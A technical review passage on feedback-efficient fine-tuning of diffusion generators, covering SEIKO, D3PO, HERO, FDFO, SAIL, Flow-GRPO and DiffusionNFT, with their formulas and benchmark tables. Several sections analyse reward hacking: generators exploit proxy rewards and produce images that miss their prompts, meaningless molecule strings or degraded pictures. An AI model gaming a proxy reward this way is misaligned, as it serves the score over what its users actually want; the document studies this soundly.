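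The experiments did not follow this schedule. The published settings list one fixed KL weight for each task. If β is fixed and α is much smaller, the same algebra gives approximately p_pre · exp( (f₁ + … + fᵢ) / β ). The exponent is a sum instead of an average, so each round pushes the generator further from the pretrained one.

### Regret and fixed budgets

Bandit researchers usually measure efficiency by regret, which is how far a learner's choices fall short, on average, of the best alternative. To define it for generators, Uehara and colleagues take the value of a generator to be J(p) = E[r(x)] − α · KL(p ‖ p_pre), where r is the target reward. They then prove that, with high probability and for any competing generator q,

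J(q) − (1/K) · Σᵢ J(pᵢ) ≤ (2/K) · Σᵢ E[ gᵢ(x) ], with x drawn from pᵢ

The left side is the regret over K rounds. The right side is twice the average bonus on the samples that SEIKO's generators produce.

The proof first replaces the target reward r with the optimistic reward fᵢ. This cannot lower the competitor's value, because fᵢ is never below r. For SEIKO's generators, fᵢ exceeds r by at most 2gᵢ, since the reward model may overestimate r by up to gᵢ and the bonus adds another gᵢ. These excesses make up the right side of the bound. The proof then sums the remaining gaps in optimistic value between q and each pᵢ. When β grows by α in each round, most terms in this sum cancel, and the rest are never positive. SEIKO can therefore do badly only while its generators produce samples with large bonuses, and querying those samples shrinks the bonuses.

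If the reward is linear in d features, the bound is proportional to d/√K, apart from logarithmic factors. The theory uses one sample per round, so K is also the number of queries, and halving the bound takes four times as many queries. The bound is loose at realistic budgets. With 200 features and 2,000 queries, for example, d/√K is about 4.5, but the theory assumes rewards between 0 and 1.

The guarantee also depends on three assumptions that the experiments meet only in part:

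- The uncertainty estimate must cover the reward model's error on every feasible sample. The linear bonus does so, with high probability, if the target reward really is linear in the features and C is large enough. The maximum of three or four neural networks comes with no such guarantee.
- Training must find the exact optimum in each round. In practice, a neural network takes a limited number of gradient steps, and Uehara and colleagues kept the distribution of the starting noise fixed, while the theorem also optimises over it.
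- The target reward must be zero for anything the pretrained generator cannot produce. This is plausible for a laboratory, since a sequence that doesn't fold will not glow, but the LAION predictor gives a score to any image, however unnatural.

The third assumption excludes less than it seems to, because a generator that adds normally distributed noise at each step can produce almost any image with some tiny probability. In practice, the KL penalty has to be strong enough to keep the generator near natural images.

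Experiments usually measure feedback efficiency more simply, by giving every method the same number of queries and comparing the final generators. Unlike regret, this measure leaves out how good the samples were in earlier rounds.

### Results on proteins, molecules and images

Uehara and colleagues tested SEIKO on three tasks, each with four rounds of queries. The protein task was to make green fluorescent protein (GFP) brighter, with 500 queries per round and 2,000 in total. The molecule task used 10,000 queries to raise QED, an estimate of how drug-like a molecule is. For images, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on animal prompts to raise its score from the LAION aesthetic predictor. The four rounds had 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 queries, or 15,360 in total. The test prompts were six animals that had not appeared in training.

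Four other methods had the same budgets:

- Non-adaptive spends all its queries on samples from the pretrained generator, fits one reward model and fine-tunes by reward backpropagation.
- Guidance also fits a reward model to samples from the pretrained generator, but uses it for classifier guidance instead of fine-tuning.
- Online PPO has no reward model and uses the answers to its queries directly in a policy gradient with a KL penalty.
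- Greedy follows SEIKO's loop without the uncertainty bonus and with β = 0.

| Method | Protein fluorescence | Protein diversity | Molecule QED | Image aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-adaptive | 3.66 | 2.5 | 0.82 | 7.22 |
| Guidance | 3.62 | 2.7 | 0.73 | 5.78 |
| Online PPO | 3.63 | 2.5 | 0.76 | 6.13 |
| Greedy | 3.62 | 2.4 | 0.72 | 6.24 |
| SEIKO, UCB | 3.84 | 2.6 | 0.86 | 8.17 |
| SEIKO, Bootstrap | 3.87 | 2.2 | 0.88 | 7.77 |

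The scores are average target rewards minus a negligible KL term. Both versions of SEIKO beat every other method on all three tasks. Their leads over online PPO were much larger than the reported spread between runs, which was at most 0.04 for proteins and 0.33 for images.

Collecting feedback in rounds did not help by itself. Online PPO and Greedy did no better than Non-adaptive on proteins and clearly worse on molecules and images, even though Non-adaptive never queried a sample from a fine-tuned generator. Greedy may have narrowed its output too early and then used queries on near-duplicates. This would fit the diversity of its molecules, which was 0.74 compared with 0.83 to 0.88 for the other methods, but its proteins were about as varied as theirs.

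Protein diversity is the average number of single-letter edits that separate two generated sequences. Bootstrap had the highest fluorescence and the lowest diversity, at 2.2 edits. UCB scored 0.03 lower on fluorescence and had a diversity of 2.6 edits. Diversity was low for all the methods, given that the protein has 237 amino acids.

It is hard to tell which part of SEIKO produced the gains. Greedy lacks both the bonus and the second KL penalty, PPO lacks both the reward model and its gradient, and no run removed only one of these parts.

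Judging by the published settings, the bonus seems to have done little in the UCB version. The formula caps the bonus at its scale, C, which was 0.002 for proteins and 0.01 for images. If the code follows the formula, uncertainty could add no more than 0.01 to an aesthetic score of about 8. Most of UCB's lead over Greedy may therefore come from the KL penalty. This reasoning does not apply to Bootstrap, whose bonus has no such cap.

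### The target reward was itself a prediction

Uehara and colleagues trained a small network on 33,637 sequences from an existing dataset to predict their fluorescence, and used its predictions to answer SEIKO's queries. They trained the protein generator on the same sequences. The generated proteins were never measured in a laboratory, so the score of 3.87 is a predicted brightness, and the predictor can be wrong about new sequences like any other reward model. The molecule task also used a trained predictor, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

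No person rated the images either, whereas *HERO* (Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats human feedback as the scarce resource. The LAION predictor may also have been unusually easy for SEIKO to learn, because it is a simple function of an image's CLIP embedding. In a later rerun that followed SEIKO's method of fitting a reward model, the fitted model was also a small network on top of CLIP. Human ratings are unlikely to match a reward model's features so closely.

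The rerun was possible because Uehara and colleagues had released their code for the image task. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, used the same 15,360 queries, divided into the same four rounds. They also measured ImageReward, which is sensitive to whether an image matches its prompt, and diversity, as the average distance between image features from a network called DreamSim. They compared SEIKO with PPO and with their own method, SQDF:

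| Method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with KL penalty | 6.63 | −1.35 | 0.44 |
| SEIKO, Bootstrap | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.24 |
| SEIKO, UCB | 7.49 | −1.08 | 0.32 |
| SQDF, Bootstrap | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.53 |
| SQDF, UCB | 7.87 | 1.10 | 0.54 |

SEIKO still had a higher aesthetic score than PPO, but its images no longer matched their prompts well. On the similar prompts used for training, the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5 had an ImageReward of 0.93 and a diversity of 0.75. Each result is an average over only three runs, and SEIKO's ImageReward varied a lot between them, with standard deviations of 0.64 and 0.96, but the drop is too large to be explained by chance alone.

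SEIKO succeeded by the experiment's own measure, because the LAION score was the target reward. But for a user who wants recognisable animals, that score is only a proxy, and the result looks like reward hacking. Feedback efficiency does not prevent this, because a method that needs fewer queries to raise a reward can also need fewer to exploit its flaws.

The uncertainty bonus was probably not the main cause of the damage, since SQDF used the same two kinds of bonus and kept its ImageReward above 1. SQDF trains the generator differently. It denoises a stored noisy image by one step, then applies a consistency model, a network that predicts the finished image in one step. It backpropagates the reward gradient through this short path and gives less weight to the early denoising steps. Stored images from earlier training also help preserve variety.

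Kang and colleagues also used different KL penalty weights, 1 for SQDF and 0.01 for SEIKO. They took the SEIKO weight from the official code, although the SEIKO paper lists a weight of 1 for the image task. If the two weights are comparable, SEIKO had a much weaker penalty, which could explain part of the difference in image quality.

### Later tests on molecules and proteins

*On the Design Space of Discrete Diffusion Online Adaptation for Molecular Optimization* (2026) examines the parts of such a loop separately, unlike the SEIKO experiments. Its generators are discrete diffusion models, which fill in hidden letters of a sequence instead of removing Gaussian noise. The tasks were to find small molecules that bind to six protein targets and to improve three families of proteins.

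SEIKO adds uncertainty to the generator's training reward, while these experiments used it to choose which samples to query. Ten small networks predicted the reward of each generated candidate. The program then drew a random score for each candidate from a normal distribution, with the average prediction as the mean and the spread of the predictions as the standard deviation, and queried the candidates with the highest scores. This method, called Thompson sampling, can select a candidate with a mediocre average prediction if the networks' predictions for it vary widely.

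The study combined Thompson sampling with two changes to the training reward. One concentrates training on the top fifth of scores. The other gives extra reward to samples that the current generator rarely produces. The experimenters tried all eight combinations on the small-molecule tasks and recorded the best score found within 1,000 queries, averaged over 30 runs:

| Changes to the training reward | Without Thompson sampling | With Thompson sampling |
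|---|---|---|
| Neither | −1.06 | −0.80 |
| Focus on top scores | −0.86 | −0.54 |
| Extra reward for rare samples | −0.43 | +0.54 |
| Both | −0.20 | +1.13 |

Thompson sampling added only 0.26 by itself, but 1.33 when both reward changes were in place. According to the study, when a generator produces only familiar molecules, the networks' predictions differ little, so uncertainty doesn't help choose useful queries. If that is right, a strong penalty for leaving the previous round's distribution could make SEIKO's bonus less effective. On the protein tasks, the two reward changes mattered less and Thompson sampling gave the clearest gain, probably because those generators had been trained on a single protein family and already produced good candidates.

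Without a separate penalty for invalid strings, the extra reward for rare samples also caused the generator to stop producing valid molecules within the first hour of training and concentrate on meaningless strings with high predicted rewards. SEIKO's theory excludes this failure by assuming that infeasible samples get a reward of zero, but the binding predictor can score any string of characters.

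The same study measured efficiency by counting the queries needed to reach a given score. The full loop needed about 58 times fewer queries on small molecules, and about 16 times fewer on proteins, than the best method that searched with a frozen generator. These queries also went to learned predictors. The advantage held when checked with Boltz-2, a slower and more accurate predictor of binding.

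A GFP experiment in *Structure-aware Reinforcement Learning for Protein Directed Evolution* (2026) supports SEIKO's decision to refit a reward model instead of training on the queries directly. The paper uses reinforcement learning to improve proteins over repeated rounds of selection, and a program again stood in for the laboratory. The average score was 1.00 with a reward model refitted in every round, but only 0.41 when the same number of queries served directly as the training reward. Unlimited direct queries gave 1.07, so the reward model made up for most of the missing feedback. However, diversity was only 4.9 with the reward model, compared with 12.9 with unlimited queries.

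Antibody researchers have used similar cycles with real measurements. *Lab-in-the-loop therapeutic antibody design with deep learning* (2025) describes a system that combines generative models, property predictors and a program that selects which designs to test. Over four rounds, a laboratory tested more than 1,800 antibody variants and, for ten of the eleven starting antibodies, found variants that bound 3 to 100 times better. *Guided Sequence-Structure Generative Modeling for Iterative Antibody Optimization* combines a diffusion model with laboratory measurements that accumulate each round. Both systems differ from SEIKO, so they support the general cycle of designing, measuring and updating, but not SEIKO's particular bonus and penalties.

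With very few queries, it may be better not to fine-tune at all. *Steering Generative Models with Experimental Data for Protein Fitness Optimization* studies guidance with only a few hundred labelled proteins. It found that guiding a diffusion model had advantages over fine-tuning a protein language model with reinforcement learning, and that guidance combined well with a selection rule similar to Thompson sampling. Guidance did poorly in the SEIKO experiments, but there it was trained only on samples from the pretrained generator, with no later rounds to improve it.

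## Training on live human judgements: D3PO, HERO and a four-hour session

A program answered every query in the SEIKO experiments. A person would have needed more than two hours to answer the image task's 15,360 queries at half a second each, the pace that Hiranaka and colleagues measured for quick good-or-bad decisions. Feedback efficiency with live judgements therefore depends on how much a method can learn from each one. D3PO (2023) updates the generator directly from people's choices. HERO (2025) turns a rough sorting of images into finer rewards, and Finite Difference Flow Optimization (2026) learns from the difference between two similar images.

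### D3PO trains no reward model

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, adapted direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for language models. DPO takes the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective and solves it for the reward:

r(x, c) = β · log( p_opt(x | c) / p_ref(x | c) ) + β · log Z(c)

For two outputs with the same prompt, Z(c) cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only this difference. DPO puts the generator in the place of p_opt and minimises

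−log σ( β · log( p_θ(w) / p_ref(w) ) − β · log( p_θ(l) / p_ref(l) ) )

where w is the output that a person preferred and l is the one they rejected. The loss falls as the generator makes w more likely and l less likely, relative to the reference model.

With a diffusion model, p_θ(w) would have to cover a whole denoising path, which means storing gradients for 20 to 50 intermediate images. Yang and colleagues estimated that this takes more than 100 GB of memory, even with LoRA. D3PO instead applies the loss one step at a time, comparing each step on the path to the preferred image with the same step on the path to the rejected one. This assumes that every step towards the preferred image was the better one, so it assigns credit as crudely as DDPO does. The derivation also leaves out the normalising constants, which cancel at the first step, where both paths start from the same noise, but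 not at later steps, where the noisy images differ.

Yang and colleagues first replaced the human judge with a program that compared images by file size or LAION score. Over 400 rounds of 80 images each, D3PO did about as well as DDPO and DPOK, even though it received only which image scored higher and those methods received the scores themselves.

They then used human judgements for goals that had no reliable reward model:

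- For the prompt "1 hand", people marked the deformed images among 1,000 in each of five rounds, and the program treated every unmarked image as better than every marked one.
- For safety, one person labelled 1,000 images in each of ten rounds and a second person checked the labels.
- For agreement with the prompt, 16 people compared 4,000 pairs in each of ten rounds, or 40,000 pairs in total.

Five other people judged the result of the third experiment on 300 prompts. They chose D3PO's image as the best match 55.7% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the original model's and 18.7% and 11% for those of two simpler fine-tuning methods.

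Unlike SEIKO, D3PO has no separate reward model whose errors training could exploit. But it learns only from images that people have judged, so it needs thousands of judgements for each goal. In the experiments with people, the newly trained generator became the reference model after every round, so the KL penalty did not keep later rounds close to the original model.

### HERO turns sorting into a continuous reward

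HERO trains on one prompt at a time, and each round has five stages:

1. The generator produces 64 or 128 images. A person marks each one as good or bad and picks the best of the good ones.
2. The program trains a small network that converts each image into a list of 4,096 numbers, its representation. The training moves good images closer to the best one and bad images further from it.
3. The reward for each image is the cosine similarity between its representation and that of the best image. It can range from −1 to 1, and the best image itself gets 1.
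4. DDPO updates the generator with these rewards, using only the last few denoising steps to save time.
5. The next batch starts from noise close to the noise that produced good images. Half of the new images start near the noise behind the best image, and the rest start near the noise behind the good ones.

The second stage uses a triplet loss, which compares the best image with one good and one bad image:

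max( 0, S(best, bad) − S(best, good) + 0.5 )

S is the cosine similarity, computed here after a few extra layers. If the good image has a similarity of 0.9 to the best one and the bad image 0.2, the loss is zero. With similarities of 0.6 and 0.4 the loss is 0.3, and training pushes them further apart. (The published formula has the two similarities the other way round, which would push good images away from the best one and is presumably a misprint.)

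The continuous reward distinguishes good images that are nearly the best from those that are barely acceptable, although the person never ranked them. To test whether this matters, Hiranaka and colleagues trained variants of HERO on a prompt asking for a narcissus by a spring and its reflection in the water. The full method produced a correct image 91% of the time. A reward of 1 for good images and 0 for bad ones reached 78%. Rewarding similarity to the average good image reached 82%, or 76% without the trained network. Each figure comes from 200 images.

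Like DDPO, HERO needs an original model that already produces some good images. Its design also favours repetition, because an exact copy of the best image would earn the highest possible reward and half of each new batch starts from noise close to the noise that produced that image. Hiranaka and colleagues measured slightly less diversity than in the original model. The runs lasted only eight or nine rounds, and the person picked a new best image in each round, which probably limited the loss.

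### What HERO's labels bought

The claim of four times less feedback comes from the "1 hand" prompt. A hand counted as correct if it had exactly five fingers, one of them a thumb, in a physically possible pose. After nine rounds of 128 images, or 1,152 labels, Hiranaka and colleagues reached a success rate of 34.2%, up from 11.9% for the original Stable Diffusion 1.5. D3PO had reached 33.3% with 5,000 labels.

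That comparison ignores the time spent choosing a best image, which was up to about 10 seconds per round. With that time included, HERO needed about 11 minutes of human work, while 5,000 quick labels would take about 42 minutes, so the saving is closer to 3.8 times. A larger uncertainty is that the D3PO figure comes from D3PO's own paper, where different people decided which hands looked normal. Both methods left about two thirds of the hands wrong. DreamBooth, which fine-tunes a generator on a few example images, got 28% right with just four images that the evaluators had picked from the first batch.

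Four other prompts had 512 labels each, in eight rounds of 64 images. Besides DreamBooth, Hiranaka and colleagues tried a longer prompt written by GPT-4, with no training, and DDPO with PickScore as the reward, for 50 rounds instead of eight. The success rates were:

| Prompt | Original model | Longer prompt | DreamBooth | DDPO on PickScore | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One blue rose in a vase | 35.4% | 47.9% | 47.9% | 71.0% | 80.7% |
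| Black cat in a cardboard box | 42.2% | 36.5% | 45.3% | 55.5% | 75.0% |
| Narcissus and its reflection | 40.6% | 27.6% | 85.4% | 61.5% | 91.2% |
| Mountains from a train window | 41.2% | 93.8% | 92.2% | 37.5% | 99.5% |

HERO had the highest rate on every prompt, but the labels helped much more on some prompts than on others. They helped most with the cat, where HERO beat every other method by a wide margin. For the mountains, the longer prompt reached 93.8% without any labels, and for the narcissus, DreamBooth came within six points of HERO using four chosen images.

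The mountain prompt also shows why live judgements can be useful even when reward models already exist. PickScore was trained on 584,000 preference pairs, but fine-tuning with it did not improve the success rate. Hiranaka and colleagues suggest that people usually prefer a landscape without a window frame in the way, so a model of general preferences rewards the wrong images for this prompt.

Three people each labelled one run per prompt and then judged every method's images for that run. HERO's images were generated from the saved noise, so its success rates reflect both the new weights and the choice of starting noise. Some of what the generator learned carried over to other prompts. After it was trained on one suggestive prompt to reduce nudity, its share of safe images on 14 other risky prompts rose from 57.5% to 87.0%, again with the saved noise.

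### Finite Difference Flow Optimization learns from pairs

Most of the random noise that DDPO learns from has nothing to do with the score. McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, take the direction of the update from finished images instead. Their method, FDFO, generates two images from the same starting noise and adds a little fresh randomness along the way, so that the images share a layout but differ in details. If x₀ and x̂₀ are the finished images and R is the reward, the update direction is

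( R(x̂₀) − R(x₀) ) · ( x̂₀ − x₀ )

This product always points from the worse image towards the better one, because the image difference runs from x₀ to x̂₀ and the first factor turns negative, reversing it, when x̂₀ scores lower. FDFO divides the image difference by its mean squared size so that pairs with large differences don't dominate, then trains the generator to shift every step of both paths in this direction.

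The method assumes that a small change to a noisy image changes the finished image in roughly the same way, an approximation similar to SERF's. McAllister and colleagues support it with an analysis of a simplified version, which adds a small random perturbation of variance σ² at one step. The average of the product above is then approximately

σ² · J Jᵀ · ∇R̃(x₀)

J is the derivative of the finished image with respect to the noisy one, and R̃ is the reward averaged over similar images. FDFO therefore roughly follows the gradient of a smoothed reward, without needing the reward model's gradient. The experiments show little sign that this smoothing helps, although it should flatten the narrow spikes that Kim and Sim blame for reward hacking. After 200 rounds, an independent score for prompt alignment was 82.1 for FDFO and 81.5 when McAllister and colleagues instead used the actual gradient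 of the reward at the finished image.

When a program judged the images, FDFO reduced diversity about as much as Flow-GRPO did at the same reward, and very long training over-saturated the colours. But FDFO was faster, which let McAllister and colleagues replace the program with a person.

### Four hours with one labeller

A person's choice between two images is enough to determine the direction of an FDFO update, because the direction depends only on the sign of the reward difference. In the prototype, one of the paper's authors compared 3,200 pairs in about four hours, with no reward model and no earlier preference data. The 50 rounds of labelling and training averaged 64 pairs each, and each pair took about 4.5 seconds on average, including any waiting. In the experiments with automatic rewards, each round used 432 pairs, and the images looked best after about 200 rounds. At the same pace,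 a person would need about 108 hours to label 200 rounds of that size.

The session shows that one person can judge images from the current generator fast enough to train it in four hours. McAllister and colleagues also state that four hours would have been far too short for methods like Flow-GRPO. The automatic experiments make this claim plausible, but the team did not test it with a human labeller.

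It is much weaker evidence that the images improved. The published results are sample images from successive rounds, with no measured success rate and no ratings by other people. An author knows what the method is supposed to achieve and may unintentionally favour changes that show up well in a figure. Even a careful labeller's taste may differ from other people's. In the HERO experiments, one evaluator preferred green mountains and another preferred snowy ones, and the images from their two models still reflected these preferences on a new prompt about a hiker.

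Whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose. In *When Optimization Meets Human Intent*, a review of research on fitting diffusion models to human wishes, Yan and Cheng (2026) argue that a system should be judged by the people it is meant to serve. If a model is for one person, that person is the right judge. A claim that the method makes better images in general needs ratings from other people, who don't know which model produced which image. D3PO's test of how well images matched their prompts came closest, because it used separate people for training and evaluation.

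### Four units of efficiency

A method can save one resource by using more of another, so "efficient" means little without a unit.

| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | Judgements that people give | Time per judgement, and all computing | "1 hand": 1,152 for HERO, 5,000 for D3PO |
| Reward evaluations | Samples that a program scores | The cost of generating the samples and training on them | FDFO: 864 images per round |
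| Training steps | Updates to the generator's weights | How much data each update uses | FDFO: 4 per round, each using 8,640 noisy images |
| GPU time | Computing for generation, scoring and training | Human time; the result also depends on hardware and code | FDFO: about 26 minutes per round on one H200 GPU |

FDFO's timings show that GPU time can fall without any reduction in reward evaluations. Scoring 864 images with PickScore and a vision-language model takes about 47 seconds, or 3% of the computing in a round. When McAllister and colleagues reduced the number of denoising steps from 40 to 10, the estimated GPU time per round fell from 26 minutes to 7, but the number of reward evaluations stayed the same, so if people supplied the scores, they would have just as much labelling to do.

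The headline speed-up also has two causes. FDFO reached a given reward 19 times faster than Flow-GRPO in GPU time when both used 40 steps. The official Flow-GRPO code took about 1.7 times as long per round, mostly because of software overheads. The remaining factor of about 11 comes from FDFO needing fewer rounds. Only this factor would reduce the amount of feedback needed, because both methods score 864 images per round.

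Training steps are the hardest unit to compare. Hiranaka and colleagues list 144 update iterations for HERO and 500 for D3PO on the "1 hand" prompt. Each figure is the label count divided by the batch size, which is 8 for HERO and 10 for D3PO, so the iterations add no evidence of efficiency beyond the label counts.

In live training, the person has to wait while the model trains. A round of HERO on the "1 hand" prompt took about 75 seconds of labelling, followed by about 150 seconds of training. HERO trains on only the last few steps, and without this shortcut the wait would have been ten minutes. Yan and Cheng point out that such delays reduce the number of alternatives a user can try, so a slower method may serve the user worse even if each image scores higher.

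*SAIL* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) went furthest in using computation to reduce the need for human labels. It trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DPO on 50,000 human comparisons from an existing dataset, about 6% of the 0.8 million that an earlier DPO model had used. A generator trained this way can also act as a reward model, because DPO expresses the reward through the ratio of the trained model to the reference model. SAIL gives an image a high score if the trained model removes noise from it more accurately than the starting model does. Over three rounds, the generator produced eight images for each of 50,000 new prompts, and SAIL ranked them and trained the generator on the best and worst of each eight.

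SAIL ended with an ImageReward score of 0.23 and a PickScore of 21.00, compared with 0.21 and 21.07 for the model trained on all the human comparisons. It matched that model with far fewer labels, but it had to generate 400,000 images and run two networks on ten noisy copies of each. It also reintroduced a learned reward that no one checks during training, so if the first 50,000 comparisons teach the generator a mistaken preference, its own rankings can reinforce that mistake.

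## Flow-GRPO: training on rewards that a program can check

Some prompts ask for things that a program can check, such as four giraffes or a sign with particular words on it. Training on these prompts requires no human labeller or model of human taste. Flow-GRPO, which Liu and colleagues released in May 2025, brought online policy gradients to flow-matching models and mainly used rewards based on such checks. Much later work builds on it. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes rapid growth in this work since mid-2025, with applications in video, speech and 3D generation.

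The rewards give partial credit. For a counting prompt, the reward is 1 − |drawn − requested| / requested, so three giraffes instead of four earn 0.75. For a prompt about colour or position, the image earns part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest for the right colour or position. When the prompt asks for a sign, a program reads the text in the image and lowers the reward for each character that differs from the requested text. These rewards are still proxies, because the object detector behind GenEval is a neural network and does not measure anything the prompt leaves out, including whether the image looks good.

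### Adding noise to a deterministic sampler

To pre-train a flow-matching model such as Stable Diffusion 3.5, developers mix an image x₀ with pure noise z in the proportion xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·z, where t now runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). The network learns to predict the velocity v = z − x₀. The usual sampler starts at t = 1 and repeatedly takes a step of length h:

xₜ₋ₕ = xₜ − h·v

Policy gradients cannot use this sampler directly. They raise or lower the probability of each step, but here each noisy image has only one possible successor, so there is no spread of outcomes to shift. They also learn by comparing different attempts, and the only thing that varies between attempts is the starting noise. Flow-GRPO therefore replaces the step with a random one:

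xₜ₋ₕ = xₜ − h·[ v + (σₜ²/2t)·(xₜ + (1 − t)·v) ] + σₜ·√h·ε

Here ε is fresh noise from a standard normal distribution and σₜ sets its strength. If the velocity is exact, xₜ + (1 − t)·v equals z, so this expression is the network's estimate of the noise in the image. The added term in the brackets removes a little extra noise, and the last term replaces it with fresh noise. For very small steps the two effects balance, so the noisy images at each t have the same distribution as with the ordinary sampler, although individual images follow different paths.

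Each step now samples from a normal distribution with a fixed variance, as in DDPO, so the KL penalty for a step is a multiple of the squared difference between the velocities predicted by the trained and reference models.

The trainer has to choose how much noise to add. Liu and colleagues set σₜ = a·√(t/(1 − t)) and found that learning was slow at a = 0.1 and fast at 0.7. Raising a from 0.7 to 1.0 gave no further improvement, and higher values ruined the images, so every reward was zero. In *ExploreNet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to set how much noise each part of the image gets. This raised the score on GenEval2, a newer benchmark, by 14% over Flow-GRPO. Raising the noise everywhere to the same average variance did worse than plain Flow-GRPO.

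Flow-GRPO also saves time by using 10 denoising steps during training and the normal 40 afterwards. The 10-step images have blurred details and shifted colours, but training became more than four times faster with no loss of final reward. The update only compares images for the same prompt, which all share these defects.

### Advantages within a group

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, comes from research on language models. For each prompt the generator produces a group of images, 24 in Flow-GRPO, and image i with reward rᵢ gets the advantage

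Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean of the group ) / standard deviation of the group

DDPO used a running average for each prompt in the same role. As *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) points out, every denoising step of an image gets the same advantage. Training then maximises the average, over images and steps, of

min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ) − β·KL

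where ρ is the same probability ratio as in DDPO and ε is now a small fixed number. The first term is the PPO safeguard written as a formula, in which the function clip keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) notes that if the weights never change between generating images and training on them, ρ is always 1 and clipping has no effect, which leaves only the KL penalty to hold the model back.

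Suppose a group has four images with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If the rewards are instead 0.801, 0.800, 0.799 and 0.800, the mean is 0.800 and the standard deviation is about 0.0007, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0. A difference of a thousandth, which may only be error in the reward, now changes the weights more than the difference between success and failure did in the first group. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

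To test how much the spread of rewards matters, Li and colleagues generated 16 images per prompt and trained on the eight with the smallest spread of rewards, the eight with the largest, or a random eight. Training was fastest with the largest spread and slowest with the smallest. Magnified noise is less of a problem for rules such as GenEval's, whose scores change in large steps, than for PickScore and other learned rewards, which vary continuously. In GenEval, one missing giraffe out of four lowers the score by 0.25. Some later methods leave out the division by the standard deviation.

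### Results with and without the KL penalty

Flow-GRPO raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.63 to 0.95, compared with 0.84 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The score for position improved most, from 0.24 to 0.99, and counting rose from 0.50 to 0.95. Attribute binding, which means giving each of two objects its own colour, rose from 0.52 to 0.86 but remained the lowest-scoring skill after training. A separate run raised text-rendering accuracy from 59% to 92%.

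The skills partly carried over to new cases. A model trained on 60 object classes scored 0.90 on prompts about 20 other classes, up from 0.64. After training on prompts for two to four objects, the model drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%.

Liu and colleagues ran each task with and without the KL penalty and scored the results on DrawBench, a set of varied prompts unrelated to the training tasks. DeQA is a model that rates distortions and other visible flaws, with higher scores for cleaner images:

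| Training reward | KL penalty | Score on the training task | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 0.63 / 0.59 / 21.72 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | no | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text rendering | no | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text rendering | yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | no | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

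Without the KL penalty, both rule-based rewards damaged the images, as expected, since neither reward measures appearance. The penalty prevented most of the damage and barely lowered the task scores. It also preserved variety under PickScore, where the unpenalised model collapsed to one style. Training was slower with the penalty. Black and colleagues had suspected that a KL penalty might do no more than early stopping, but here the penalised runs reached the same high reward with better images. Liu and colleagues still saw occasional reward hacking on certain prompts.

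*DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) appeared in the same month and adds noise to the sampler in the same way. It covers video as well as images and leaves out the KL penalty by default, because Xue and colleagues saw little difference in performance without it. All the samples in a group start from the same noise, since different starting noise had led to instability and reward hacking in video. When they trained the image model FLUX on HPSv2.1 alone, the HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.304 to 0.372 but GenEval fell from 0.659 to 0.561, and models trained this way tended to produce unnatural, "oily" pictures. Adding a CLIP reward for agreement with the prompt raised GenEval to 0.687. Because the two rewards have different scales, Xue and colleagues added their advantages rather than their raw scores.

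### DiffusionNFT learns on the noising process

Flow-GRPO trains on the denoising path, so it has to use a random sampler and store every intermediate image. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, returned to the procedure of pre-training, in which the program adds noise to a finished image and the network predicts the velocity. Their method needs only the finished images and their scores:

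1. The generator produces 24 images per prompt with any sampler.
2. The program subtracts the group's mean reward from each raw reward, divides by a constant Z, limits the result to the range from −1 to 1 and rescales it to a number r between 0 and 1. An average image gets ½.
3. It adds fresh noise to each image. The true velocity v is then known, and so is the prediction v_old of the generator that produced the image.
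4. It trains the new prediction v_θ on a loss with a positive and a negative part.

In the simplest setting, the loss is

r·‖ v_θ − v ‖² + (1 − r)·‖ (2·v_old − v_θ) − v ‖²

The first part of the loss is the ordinary pre-training loss, with more weight on good images. In the second part, 2·v_old − v_θ is the reflection of the new prediction about the old one. Suppose that, in one coordinate, the old prediction is 0.5 and the true velocity is 0.7. A perfect image (r = 1) pulls the new prediction to 0.7. The worst image (r = 0) pulls the reflection to 0.7, which moves the new prediction to 0.3. An average image (r = ½) pulls equally in both directions and leaves the prediction at 0.5. If Z is the standard deviation over all prompts, every image in a group with nearly equal rewards has r close to ½, so the loss does not magnify the tiny differences between them. Using the group's own standard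 deviation would magnify them.

Without the negative part, rewards collapsed almost at once. Training was also unstable when the image generator copied the new weights immediately, so Zheng and colleagues moved its weights toward the new ones gradually.

In direct comparisons on four tasks, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO in running time. It reached 0.98 on GenEval in about 1,000 iterations, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. DiffusionNFT started at only 0.24 because Zheng and colleagues had switched off classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. The same model starts at 0.63 with guidance, so part of the rise from 0.24 makes up for the missing guidance. Without guidance, each image from the trained model takes half as much computation to generate.

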